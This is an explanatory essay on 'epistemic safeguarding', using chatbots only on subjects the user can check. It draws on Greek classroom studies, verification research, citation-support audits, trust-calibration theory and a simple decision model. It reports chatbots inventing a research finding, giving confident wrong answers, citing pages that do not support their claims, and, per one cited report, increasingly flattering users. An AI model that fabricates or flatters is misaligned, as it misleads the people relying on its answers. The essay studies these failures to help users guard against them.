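# Epistemic safeguarding: using chatbots only on subjects one can check, what this protects against and what it costs

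## What epistemic safeguarding is and where the term comes from

Epistemic safeguarding is the practice of using a chatbot only on subjects one already knows well enough to judge whether its answers are right. The term comes from Tryfon Sivenas's *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education* (2025), a study of Greek high-school students who had just watched a chatbot get facts wrong. "Epistemic" means to do with knowledge, and the user hopes to protect their own beliefs. People were already giving versions of this advice within days of OpenAI launching its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022.

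Sam Illingworth's *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026) describes an incident that shows the appeal of the practice. In April 2026 he asked Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, to summarise a paper he had written with Kirsten Jack in 2018. According to the summary, the paper proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth and Jack had run poetry workshops with people living with mental health needs in Manchester and with asylum seekers and refugees in Bristol, then read the poems to find out what the participants knew and thought about environmental change. They had not studied memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The summary also gave the wrong year. But it was well written and sounded like an abstract, and such an exact number makes a claim seem checked. Illingworth writes that he caught the error "only because the paper is mine."

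A chatbot is a program that replies to typed questions in conversational prose. Current chatbots use a large language model, a system trained on an enormous quantity of text, which composes a reply by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a chatbot presents fluently, as if it were fact. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a Harvard journal on misinformation, treats hallucinations as a distinct kind of misinformation, partly because the system producing them has no intentions and no awareness that would let it notice the mistake. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) would reserve the word for confident errors, meaning wrong information given without suitable qualification. In their view, a wrong answer marked as a guess is only a hypothesis and does much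 less harm.

A chatbot's wrong answers read like its right ones partly because its training rewards plausible text, and plausibility is what a reader without other information has to go on. Narayanan and Kapoor (2022) made this point in *ChatGPT is a bullshit generator*, borrowing the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech meant to persuade without regard for the truth. Their example was Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. Users posted thousands of incorrect ChatGPT answers there, all in the right style, so experts had to check each one before the site could remove it. The company banned such answers within a week.

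One might hope that the model would at least sound less sure when it is wrong. Researchers can extract confidence scores from language models, and the scores are often well calibrated, which means that answers with a score of 70% turn out right about 70% of the time. That is less useful than it sounds, because a model that attached 60% to every answer and was right 60% of the time would also be perfectly calibrated, and its scores would give no help in finding the errors. What matters for finding them is how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Yona and colleagues collect published figures for this from realistic factual questions, and most lie between 0.70 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In their simulation of a model at 0.71, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means withholding 52% of the correct answers too. Few developers will pay that price, so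 their models mostly answer. (These figures concern models working from memory, without a search engine.)

The errors have become rarer and have changed in kind. Illingworth says that he has pretty much stopped receiving references to works that do not exist. He now gets real sources, with summaries that overstate what those sources show. *AI Models No Longer Invent References, but Flatter More and More*, a Russian news report by Vladimir Gubailovsky, describes Stanford research which found that almost half of the known weaknesses of language models disappear, on average 16 months after a paper first describes them, and that the newest models hardly ever invent references. Chatbots still repeat plain falsehoods, though. When the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims then circulating online, more than one gave misinformation, in some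 cases after Full Fact had already published a correction. A lower error rate also doesn't help a reader tell whether a particular answer is wrong.

### The Greek study

Sivenas worked with 109 sixteen-year-olds in three high schools in Attica, the region around Athens, in September and October 2025. Only 34 had used a generative AI tool before, and that tool was always ChatGPT. Over three days they spent about eight hours on a course built around ChatGPT-5, which began with an hour-long lecture. They looked up topics that interested them, had the chatbot write a CV for an imaginary summer job, summarised documents and videos, generated images and set themselves quizzes. They also picked a concept they found hard, such as quadratic equations, and asked for explanations suited to children aged seven, ten and fourteen.

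Unusually, Sivenas deliberately exposed the class to the chatbot's errors. He had found factual questions that ChatGPT-5 answered with invented scientific facts or mistaken history and geography. He showed the students these failures, then had them ask the chatbot the same questions and look up the correct answers. Finally, they tried to find hallucinations on a topic they chose.

All 109 students filled in two questionnaires. On average, their attitudes to AI were mildly positive (3.24 on a five-point scale). They were modestly anxious about learning to use it (3.09 out of 7) and more worried about it replacing people (4.07). Attitude and anxiety were practically uncorrelated. Neither questionnaire measured safeguarding. The evidence for that comes from interviews with 36 volunteers.

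In those interviews, 29 students named generating new knowledge as a benefit of ChatGPT-5, making it the most common answer. After seeing the errors, though, they said they would ask about topics they already knew something about, so that they could catch a wrong answer. Seven students still expected to get new knowledge from the chatbot and did not question what it produced. Of the 36 students, 21 worried about accuracy, and nine mentioned the need to verify answers, which could take a lot of time.

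All 21 of those students had read the warning below ChatGPT's text box that it can make mistakes. Twenty of them had thought it might refer to mathematical calculations and had not connected it with false facts. A student who reads the warning that way has no reason to doubt a date or a place name, so the usual assumption that a disclaimer makes users cautious seems doubtful, at least for this group.

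Sivenas defines epistemic safeguarding as a student-driven strategy of deliberately confining the chatbot to "safe knowledge zones", where students understand enough to monitor and correct its output. He distinguishes it from two more familiar ideas, trust calibration and fact-checking. Trust calibration means adjusting trust to how reliable a system seems to be. He argues that his students were not only learning when to trust ChatGPT but also limiting where they used it, to keep control over what they came to believe. Fact-checking, the standard advice for anything a chatbot produces, begins after it has answered, whereas students who safeguard decide beforehand not to ask it certain questions. Sivenas calls this a more proactive form of AI literacy.

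The study shows that some teenagers, after a vivid demonstration of errors, arrive at this rule and can say why. The data don't support much more than that.

The students were reporting what they intended to do, in interviews of eight to ten minutes, within days of watching the chatbot fail on questions that Sivenas had selected because it failed on them. Nobody tracked what they typed in the following weeks, and no comparison group took the course without the prepared errors. The students also knew what the lesson had been about, which may have influenced what they said. People don't reliably act on good intentions in this area. *Emerging trends*, a 2024 article on when users can trust chatbots, reports that after considerable class discussion of hallucinations, many students still handed in essays full of misinformation that they should have caught. Those students had failed to fact-check,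 which is a different task from staying off unfamiliar subjects. The Greek data don't show which is easier to keep up. Staying off might be easier, since it takes no extra work at the moment of use, or harder, since unfamiliar subjects are where people most want help.

It is also unclear how many students adopted the strategy. Sivenas gives no separate number, and in his discussion he writes only "many". His figure of 29 is for students who saw new knowledge as a benefit, which the seven unquestioning students also did. The two figures add up to 36, but they may overlap rather than separate students who adopted the strategy from those who did not. If the seven are among the 29, at most 22 of that group adopted it.

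Sivenas observes that the students often asked the chatbot to explain material they already partly understood, with requests such as "explain it like I'm seven years old". He takes this as a sign that they were deepening existing knowledge. But the course had told them to make almost exactly that request, which may explain some of the pattern.

Sivenas calls the concept preliminary, notes that he used a convenience sample from one part of Greece, and says that nobody has yet measured the strategy's psychological impact or its effect on learning. He leaves open whether it is a beginner's strategy that students might drop as they gain experience or a lasting part of how people use chatbots.

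An earlier study from the same researcher shows the same pattern but doesn't use the term. In *Artificial Intelligence in Secondary Education*, Sivenas and Maragkaki (2026) describe a lesson of about two hours that they taught to 45 students in May 2024, using the older model GPT-4o. The demonstration of error was much lighter. The students had the chatbot write a five-question quiz and then answer it, to show that it could get its own questions wrong. Before the lesson, 42 of the 45 had believed that the chatbot never made mistakes. Afterwards, 33 named new knowledge as a benefit, and the researchers say that these students would use the chatbot for topics they knew fully or in part, because they had understood that it could err. Another 13 would use it for new knowledge without considering error. Those figures add up to 46, one more than the number of students, so either at least one student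 falls in both groups or there was a counting error.

This adds a little support, because the pattern appeared with a different model, a milder demonstration and anonymous written answers instead of interviews, more than a year before Sivenas had a term for it. But the lead researcher and region were the same, the tasks were very similar, and the results again depended on what students said they would do. As of early December 2026, no other published study appears to have used the term, tested the strategy or built a scale to measure it.

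### The rule before the name

The label rests on one small body of work, but adults were recommending the rule well before Greek students came up with it. In December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out, Narayanan and Kapoor warned that "you can't tell when it's wrong unless you already know the answer". They still thought chatbots could be very useful for three kinds of task: those where the user can easily check the answer, such as finding a bug in a program; those where truth is irrelevant, such as writing fiction; and those such as translation, where the training text itself contains something like a source of truth.

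In January 2023 Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a lawyer working on AI and data policy, put much the same idea into a flowchart titled "Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?" A library guide from Capilano University in Canada gives its wording. Tiulkanov first asks, "Does it matter if the output is true?" If it doesn't, ChatGPT is safe to use. If it does, he asks whether the user has the expertise to verify that the output is accurate. If the user lacks it, using ChatGPT is "unsafe". He then asks users who have it whether they are able and willing to take full responsibility, legal, moral or otherwise, for any inaccuracies they miss. If they are, he calls using ChatGPT "possible" rather than "safe", and tells them to verify every word and sentence.

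Tiulkanov's question about expertise amounts to epistemic safeguarding, though he does not use the term. He tells users without expertise not to use the tool, rather than suggesting they look the answer up.

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, reprinted the chart in its quick start guide to ChatGPT in higher education, and from there it spread to university websites, with small changes. The French version in Université Laval's *Est-ce que je peux utiliser un robot conversationnel?* requires "expertise or knowledge", which includes many more people than "expertise" alone. Tel Aviv University uses the chart to illustrate its advice to always verify ChatGPT's information when the facts matter. The chart is stricter than this fact-checking rule because it excludes the users who would most need to check. Royal Roads University, also in Canada, adds a note that the chart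 does not cover all the risks.

In a February 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Peter Purgathofer called the chart so oversimplified as to be dangerous. One problem is that "safe" is ambiguous. If it covers what a company may do with the things people type into its product, then in his view ChatGPT is never safe, whatever the user knows. He also doubted whether anyone can take full responsibility as Tiulkanov asks. His most interesting objection is that Tiulkanov assumes every output is either true or false. That holds for a statement of the Eiffel Tower's height, but people had also been asking ChatGPT for a song in the style of Nick Cave, which Purgathofer says is probably just bad rather than true or false.

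Tiulkanov can easily answer the objection about the song, because truth doesn't matter there and the user can answer no to the opening question and carry on. The objection is stronger for answers that mix fact with judgement, which many questions put to chatbots call for. *How to know if you can trust an artificial intelligence chatbot's answer* (2026), a column by the dean of libraries at the University of Virginia carried by the Kansas Press Association, sorts AI answers into four types: factual, interpretive, constructive and strategic. A reader can often check a factual claim against a source. An interpretation may be accurate and still depend on choices about which evidence counts, and a well-reasoned construction may be wrong for the person who receives it. One of the column's examples is the question of whether to take a daily aspirin, for which the chatbot offered more tailored guidance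 if the user gave their age and medical history. A pharmacist could confirm every sentence about the drug in such an answer and still not know whether the advice suits the person asking. The question "Do I know this subject well enough?" therefore needs to be about the kind of judgement the answer calls for, since knowing the facts may not be enough.

### A definition in three parts

Given this history, the term can be defined more narrowly than Sivenas defined it. Epistemic safeguarding is a user's decision to use a chatbot only on subjects where they can check its answers themselves.

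Epistemic safeguarding restricts which subjects a person asks a chatbot about, so the decision comes before the question. Someone who asks about anything and then checks the answers is verifying, which is a different habit. Illingworth's story makes a good case for safeguarding, but he practises verification instead. He demands the original source for every number and every statement he means to repeat, then opens it, which takes him about two minutes. He values this partly because it sometimes turns up work he had never read.

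In epistemic safeguarding, users restrict their own use of chatbots. The term doesn't cover a school that blocks chatbots for certain subjects or a developer who trains a model to decline questions when its confidence is low, because someone other than the user imposes those restrictions. A student who chooses to follow Tiulkanov's chart is safeguarding, even though someone else wrote the rule.

Epistemic safeguarding limits chatbot use to subjects on which the user can check the answers. Four of the students Sivenas interviewed were concerned about privacy, but keeping medical questions from a chatbot for that reason serves a different purpose. Familiarity with a subject doesn't guarantee the ability to check, so the Greek students' version, which covers topics they already "knew something about", is loose. Illingworth knows a good deal about research on poetry, but by his own account he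 could not have spotted the invented 27% from the summary alone if somebody else had written the paper. Sometimes checking takes little knowledge, as when a novice programmer runs the corrected code and sees that it now works. In either case, users judge for themselves whether they can check an answer, and those who overrate their knowledge can follow the rule faithfully and still accept false answers.

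## What it takes to check a chatbot's answer

Checking a chatbot's answer means comparing it with a standard that meets three requirements. Reading the answer carefully and finding nothing odd in it doesn't count. The standard must be independent, so that whatever made the answer wrong hasn't made the standard wrong as well. It must be sensitive, which means that a false answer would probably conflict with it. And the user must be able to apply it with the time and effort they can spare.

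Illingworth's 2018 paper met all three conditions as a standard for checking the summary with the invented 27%. A web page that had copied the summary would not have met the independence condition, and the paper's title page would have failed on sensitivity because it looks the same whether or not the 27% is real.

Checks vary in sensitivity, which can be measured by the detection rate, the share of wrong answers a check catches. The false rejection rate, the share of right answers it rejects, also matters, because a user could catch every wrong answer by rejecting everything. Suppose a chatbot gets one answer in ten wrong. If a user's check catches 80% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones, about 2% of the answers they accept will be wrong. If it catches only 30% of the wrong answers, about 8% of the accepted answers will be wrong, which is not much better than the 10% without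 checking.

Illingworth's two minutes are reasonable for checking one number, but twenty such claims would take him forty minutes. Long answers contain many such claims. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) cites an estimate that 88% of utterances in information-seeking conversations contain something worth checking.

### Four kinds of checking

The Greek students planned to compare answers with what they already knew. This costs almost nothing, and the knowledge is independent as long as it didn't come from the chatbot. It is sensitive only where the user remembers the particular fact at issue. Someone who has read several books on Napoleon may still not remember the day he left Elba, and a date that is a week out would get past them. (Whether people who know a subject do catch errors in it is a separate, empirical question.)

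Consulting an outside source takes longer. A textbook or an official website is usually independent of the chatbot, and checking against it is sensitive to errors if it addresses the claim itself and not just the topic. On the open web, independence has become harder to assume. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) is an audit of 26,266 sources cited by ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to *User First Intelligence* (2026), a program that detects AI-written text classified about 16% of those sources as AI-generated. Such programs make mistakes, and an AI-written page can be accurate. But if a user checks one chatbot's statement against a page that another chatbot wrote, both may contain the same error.

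Sometimes the user can test the answer by running the program, trying a spreadsheet formula on a case where they know the result, or putting the solution back into the equation. These tests often take little effort, and they are independent of the chatbot unless it also wrote them. They catch only errors that affect the chosen case.

People also check an answer by asking the same chatbot again. This takes little effort, but the two answers are not independent, since they come from the same model. If the model was guessing, a fresh conversation may well produce a conflicting answer, which tells the user that at least one of the two is wrong. But an error learned in training will tend to recur every time, so agreement between the answers means little. Asking "are you sure?" in the same conversation is worse, because the model bases its reply on text that already includes the first answer and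 the user's doubt. Asking for a source helps only if the user opens it, which amounts to consulting an outside source.

In a plausibility judgement, the user accepts or rejects the answer by how it sounds, without checking it. In practice, this can be hard to distinguish from checking. An electrician who reads that a phone charger draws 400 amps may feel only that it can't be right, but that feeling rests on years of knowing what chargers draw. A rough test is whether the user could name the fact that the answer conflicts with.

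### How students say they spot errors

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, used open questions to ask 63 senior computer engineering students at one university what hallucinations they had seen, how they identified them, and why they thought models hallucinate. Fifty-four students answered the question about identifying hallucinations, and two of the other nine wrote that they couldn't identify them.

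The researchers sorted 96 usable comments. About 44 (46%) described some form of verification, and the other 52 or so described impressions. Of the verification comments, about 31 (70%) described using something outside the model, such as lecture slides, a book, a web search or running the code. The other 13 or so (30%) described going back to the same model to repeat the question, ask it to elaborate, or ask for its sources or its confidence. So only about a third of all the comments described a check that was clearly independent of the chatbot.

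These are shares of comments, and one student could contribute several. A student who mentioned a gut feeling may also have mentioned looking things up, so the figures don't quite establish Shoufan and Esmaeil's claim that the majority of students rely on intuition.

In slightly less than half of the impressions, an answer seemed inconsistent, illogical or unexpected. Nearly a fifth concerned answers that were too long, too general or beside the point. Some students were suspicious of answers without sources, or of a chatbot that repeated itself or agreed with everything. Shoufan and Esmaeil see a paradox, because students also described wrong answers as convincing. Impressions are a poor way to find errors if the errors are convincing.

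Shoufan and Esmaeil's two categories don't fully match the definition of verification used here. A student who called an answer "illogical" may have been comparing it with something they knew, as the electrician was, and there is no separate category for that. This matters for epistemic safeguarding because that comparison is the check the Greek students planned to rely on.

Nearly a quarter of the students' 87 comments about kinds of error described wrong or non-existent references, more than any other kind. Most of the subject areas they named were computer engineering and related fields. Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that this reflects which errors students can detect more than which errors chatbots make most often. Anyone can check whether a reference exists, or run a piece of code and compare the outcome with what they expected, but flawed reasoning is much harder to notice. Shoufan and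 Esmaeil call the result a verifiability gap: chatbots are safest where the user can test the output objectively, but students also use them to explain concepts and judge arguments, where no such test is available.

Nobody measured how many errors these students caught, so their comments show only what they believe they do. These students also have unusually good access to tests, since they can run code to check it, and a history student has no equivalent way to check an essay.

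### Checking works claim by claim

People who practise epistemic safeguarding choose which subjects to ask a chatbot about, but even on a subject they know well, the claims in a single paragraph can differ in how hard they are to check. For example, a physics teacher who asks for a short account of the Fahrenheit scale can confirm from memory that water boils at 212 degrees, but would probably have to look up the year Fahrenheit proposed the scale. The teacher would also have to weigh conflicting accounts to learn how he fixed its zero.

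A computer engineering student can run a sorting program to see whether it sorts, but running it won't show whether the chatbot correctly explained why it is fast. An unfamiliar subject may still contain plenty of claims that are easy to check. Someone who knows no chemistry can confirm that a cited textbook exists or look up the boiling point of ethanol.

A rule about subjects is therefore too loose in some places and too strict in others, but the user can apply it before asking, when there are no claims to check yet.

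### Some hard cases

A program can pass all its tests and still contain a rare bug. If the bug occurs on one input in 10,000, a hundred randomly chosen tests have about a 1% chance of finding it, and it would take about 30,000 to reach 95%. A user who ran a hundred has verified that the program usually works, which may be enough for sorting holiday photos, but not that it always works. A tester who knows where such bugs tend to occur, such as with empty files or leap years, can do much better with far fewer tests.

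When a chatbot cites a real paper that doesn't support its claim, users can miss the error by checking the wrong thing. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes checking a citation as a chain from the model's claim to the citation, then to the evidence in the source, and finally to the user's validation. The chain can fail at any link. A user who clicks on the reference, finds a genuine paper with a promising title and closes the tab has checked only that the paper exists. This can't reveal the error, because the paper would exist whether or not it supported the claim.

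For a summary of a text the user hasn't read, the text itself is an excellent standard. It is independent of the chatbot and highly sensitive to errors, but using it in full means doing the reading the user wanted to avoid. Searching the document for each name and number in the summary is a quicker, partial check. It would have exposed the 27% in seconds. It would rarely catch an overstatement of a real finding, the kind of error Illingworth now mostly sees, and it would not catch the omission of the main objection.

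Translation into a language one reads poorly is even harder to check. Suppose a tenant who knows little Portuguese has a chatbot write to a landlord in Lisbon. If the tenant asks the same chatbot to translate the letter back, the model may turn a badly chosen word back into the one the tenant expected. A different translation program is more independent and would probably reveal a missing "not", but it might not show that the letter sounds rude. A fluent friend would notice both, but the tenant would have to ask a favour. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for using chatbots to translate is a reason to expect good translations in general, but it gives the tenant no way to check this letter.

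When a user asks for advice about their own life, such as whether to leave a job, there may be no standard to check the answer against at the time. They can check facts such as the notice period or the going salary. But whether leaving was wise will become clearer only later, if at all, and even then they won't see how things would have gone had they stayed.

### Answers that are not simply right or wrong

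Leo Lo, the library dean whose column the Kansas Press Association carried, sorts chatbot answers into four types and gives each its own test. The question "Is it correct?" works well only for factual answers. For those, he advises comparing the claim with an appropriate source and following any link in the answer instead of treating the answer as proof.

Lo's example of an interpretive answer came from asking Google how much screen time is too much for teenagers. The AI-generated reply gave a limit of two hours, then noted that paediatric guidance puts more weight on the quality and context of screen use. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends no exact amount for teenagers. A reader could trace the two-hour figure to a source and still not have settled the question. Lo suggests asking which evidence the system emphasised, what it left out and whether another interpretation is defensible.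 Omissions are the hardest of these to check because nothing in the answer points to them, so the user has to know the research well enough to notice them.

Lo also recommends following up by asking the system, "What is the strongest evidence for a different conclusion?" This is a good way to get leads, but it doesn't verify anything until the user looks up the evidence, because the reply comes from the same system as the answer.

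Constructive answers, such as a cover letter or a eulogy, have no single correct version. Lo judges them by purpose, audience and voice. A eulogy may be grammatical but sound nothing like the person who has to deliver it. The user is often the best available judge of a eulogy, and needs no expertise beyond having known the deceased. Any dates and anecdotes in it are still factual claims that need checking.

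Strategic answers recommend what to do. Lo suggests that users ask what personal information the system would need before its advice could apply, what is at stake and whether a qualified person should be involved. US guidance on daily aspirin, for example, calls for an individual decision that weighs the benefit to the heart against the risk of bleeding. Lo warns that a single reply can move from reporting a guideline to applying it without a change of tone. A user who began by checking facts may not notice that the reply is now giving advice.

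### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are much easier to check than to produce. A hard sudoku can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a few minutes, regardless of who filled it in or how. They need to confirm that each row, column and 3×3 box contains the digits 1 to 9 once, and that the printed clues are unchanged, because a valid grid may solve a different puzzle.

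Computer-checked proofs work in much the same way. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, published in September 2026, presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Claude wrote the proof in 11 days in a language called Lean, and it runs to 13 million lines. Mathematicians needed months to verify the 129 pages of Andrew Wiles's original proof by hand, but nobody needs to read the 13 million lines because Lean checks them. Kleppmann (2025) had argued in *Prediction* that this checking makes proof writing one of the best uses of language models. If the model hallucinates a step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

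People still have to judge whether the model proved the right thing. For Fermat's Last Theorem this is fairly easy, because the theorem fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A project by Anthropic and Theorem, a company that works on such proofs, shows that it is much harder for software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source software libraries and found long-hidden bugs. The title of Smith (2026), *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the size of the output.

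EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs covering 239 entry points, the places where testers feed data into the libraries. The proofs show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. This holds within a mathematical model of one kind of processor (RISC-V) and of the Linux operating system. The guarantee is valuable because attackers exploit memory errors, but an image library could satisfy it and still produce the wrong output, such as turning every photograph upside down.

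Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that the proofs need no outside review, but that people still have to examine the definitions, the model of the machine and the proof checker. If the proofs are about the compiled code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. Keles wants people to name the verified properties instead of speaking of "formally verified software". Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, makes the more basic point that one has to state a property before verifying it, and that some properties can't be written down in a given formal language. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, think that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Their company sells that kind of work, but Keles and Wayne come to much the same view.

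A proof checker greatly reduces what the user has to understand. They can ignore the proof, but they still have to be able to read the statement being proved and tell whether it is the one they care about.

Most questions that people put to chatbots have no such checker, and for some of them checking is as much work as answering. Negative claims are a common example. Yazan and colleagues asked participants in their experiment which global investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025, and the right answer was that none had. A single announcement would confirm that a firm had done so, but confirming that none had requires looking everywhere an announcement might be. Claims of completeness, such as "these are the main studies on the subject", have the same problem.

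### Whether sources and warnings get people to check

Many chatbots now search the web and link to sources in their answers, but people seldom use the links, even though they should make it easy to consult an outside source. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a generated summary at the top of the page. Participants clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one.

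The 1% figure probably understates checking slightly, because the researchers counted only the first three cited links and many searches are too trivial to need a check. But rates were also low in a study where checking was the task. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings were mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is very small, but the pattern matches the browsing data.

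A reader who opens a link will usually find a real page on the right topic, but the page often doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write research reports and compared each claim with the page cited for it. For the leading commercial models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the page supported the claim only 39% to 77% of the time. As the researchers raised the limit on search steps from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

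An unsupported claim may still be true. Onweller and colleagues used a language model as the judge, after calibrating it against human review, and it didn't count a claim as supported if the page didn't address the claim or the evidence was unclear. They also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, though it may not have been meant to cover them all. Companies have since released newer models. Still, the gap between relevance and support is so wide that glancing at the linked page is no substitute for reading the passage.

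Citations that users don't open may even do harm. Clark and colleagues cite an experiment in which randomly generated citations raised users' trust. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, found that people were less likely to verify an answer when its sources were highly credible, and that cues to verify made no difference. People were more likely to verify when they doubted the answer's accuracy. This is a problem for designers, because the usual remedies, respectable sources and warning labels, don't make users doubt the particular sentence they are reading.

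A button that people press seems to do more. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a pre-registered experiment with 477 people, who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one question from a prepared set and received misinformation in reply, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Some replies were highly conversational and others were drier. The researchers also gave people either no help with checking, a small warning icon, an optional verification button, or a verification button they had to press before going on.

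People trusted the conversational version more. Liao and Sundar trace this to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the habit of thinking of machines as mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, McVerry (2026) reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among those who pressed a button. When pressing was optional, nearly half pressed it.

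That is far above the 1% in the browsing data, but a prominent button in an experiment is hard to overlook, and people who chose to press it may already have been more doubtful. A bigger limitation is that every answer in the experiment was wrong, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. Liao and Sundar therefore couldn't tell whether the button helps people distinguish true answers from false ones or just makes them more suspicious of everything, which would also raise the false rejection rate.

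Yazan and colleagues gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that answered half of them correctly. Participants could consult any other source, and the researchers tracked the pages they opened. Checking was mostly a habit. Eighty-two people opened pages from non-AI sources for every question and 63 for none, and participants were no more likely to open them when the chatbot was wrong. Only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited came from links the chatbot had supplied.

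Participants who consulted more AI sources, such as another chatbot or an AI search summary, were more accurate overall, while those who opened more ordinary web pages were not. But the benefit of other AI sources was clear only where the first chatbot had been right, so they seem to have helped people keep good answers more than catch bad ones. For each question, the researchers had also chosen the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so people who searched the web could easily find the same mistake again. These results therefore don't show that a second chatbot is a better check than a web search.

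## How the strategy relates to calibrated trust

Trust calibration, the idea that Sivenas contrasts with epistemic safeguarding, comes from research on autopilots, ships and factories. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, Lee and See set out to explain why people rely on machines too much in some cases and too little in others. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take over even as it crashed the plane. When the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours, until it ran aground. But some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

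Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trusting a machine means expecting it to help with one's goals when the outcome is uncertain and a failure would hurt. That attitude influences reliance but doesn't determine it, since an operator may trust a controller and still have no time to switch it on. It also doesn't show how well someone will monitor a machine. In one experiment they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low.

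Lee and See judge trust by its calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely trust matches what the machine can do. The crew of the *Royal Majesty* trusted their navigation system too much, which is overtrust, while the paper mill operators trusted their controllers too little, which Lee and See call distrust.

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose one ship's navigation system fails once a year and another's fails once a week. If a captain who has sailed with both trusts them almost equally, the captain's trust has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability has made only a small difference to trust.

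Specificity is how much a person's trust in a system depends on the particular function or moment. A pilot with high functional specificity might trust the autopilot to hold an altitude but not to land in a crosswind. A driver with high temporal specificity trusts a lane-keeping system less once snow covers the road markings.

Good calibration alone is of limited use to a chatbot user. Their trust can exactly match the chatbot's average accuracy without helping them find its errors, and the same is true of a model's confidence scores. If their trust varied by subject, say 99% for school chemistry and 70% for local history, they could at least avoid the subjects where the chatbot is least accurate.

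### Where the two rules disagree

Calibrated trust means relying on a chatbot only as far as it is reliable, whereas epistemic safeguarding means using it only on subjects the user can check. The Greek students' plan to use ChatGPT for some subjects and not others resembles functional specificity, but they chose the subjects based on their own knowledge. A chatbot is no more accurate about Napoleon when the person asking has read three biographies of him. The two approaches probably overlap somewhat, since people have written a great deal about the subjects that schools teach, which gives a model more text to learn from. The overlap would be much smaller for someone whose expertise is in an obscure subject, such as Soviet tram tickets.

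| | The user can check | The user can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is reliable | Both rules favour using it | Calibrated trust favours using it, safeguarding doesn't |
| The chatbot is unreliable | Safeguarding allows it, calibrated trust favours caution | Both rules favour staying away |

The two approaches differ most when the chatbot is reliable and the user can't check its answer. Someone who remembers no chemistry might want to know why bread rises. Thousands of textbooks explain this, so a chatbot will almost certainly get it right, but a strict safeguarder wouldn't ask one.

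When the chatbot is unreliable and the user can check, the rules are easier to reconcile. A reader who half remembers a novel can describe the plot and ask for the title. The chatbot may offer four wrong titles first, but this does little harm because the reader will recognise the right one at once. Low trust is correct here, and the reader can still use the chatbot. Lee and See's theory covers how much to trust the chatbot, but not whether easy checking makes an untrustworthy one worth using.

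### A simple decision model

Which rule serves the user better depends on what right and wrong answers are worth. Let p be the chance that an answer is right, b the benefit of acting on a right answer and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. The user's check has a detection rate d, a false rejection rate f and a cost c. Per question, the user can then expect:

- pb − (1 − p)L from using the answer without a check
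- p(1 − f)b − (1 − p)(1 − d)L − c from checking first
- 0 from not using the chatbot

A chatbot that is right 90% of the time gives 90 right answers and 10 wrong ones per 100 questions. If acting on a right answer gains the user b = 10 and acting on a wrong one loses 50, in any unit, then acting on all 100 without checking gains 900 and loses 500. The net gain is 400, or 4 per question. A user whose check catches 80% of errors but also rejects 5% of right answers (f = 0.05) discards 4.5 right answers and acts on the other 85.5, gaining 855. The user also acts on the 2 wrong answers that the check misses, losing 100. Checking all 100 answers at c = 1 each subtracts another 100, which leaves 655, or 6.55 per question.

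| p | L | d | Unchecked use | Checked use | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50 | 0.8 | 4 | 6.55 | Check |
| 0.90 | 50 | 0.2 | 4 | 3.55 | Use without checking |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.8 | 9.4 | 8.305 | Use without checking |
| 0.99 | 500 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 7.405 | Check |
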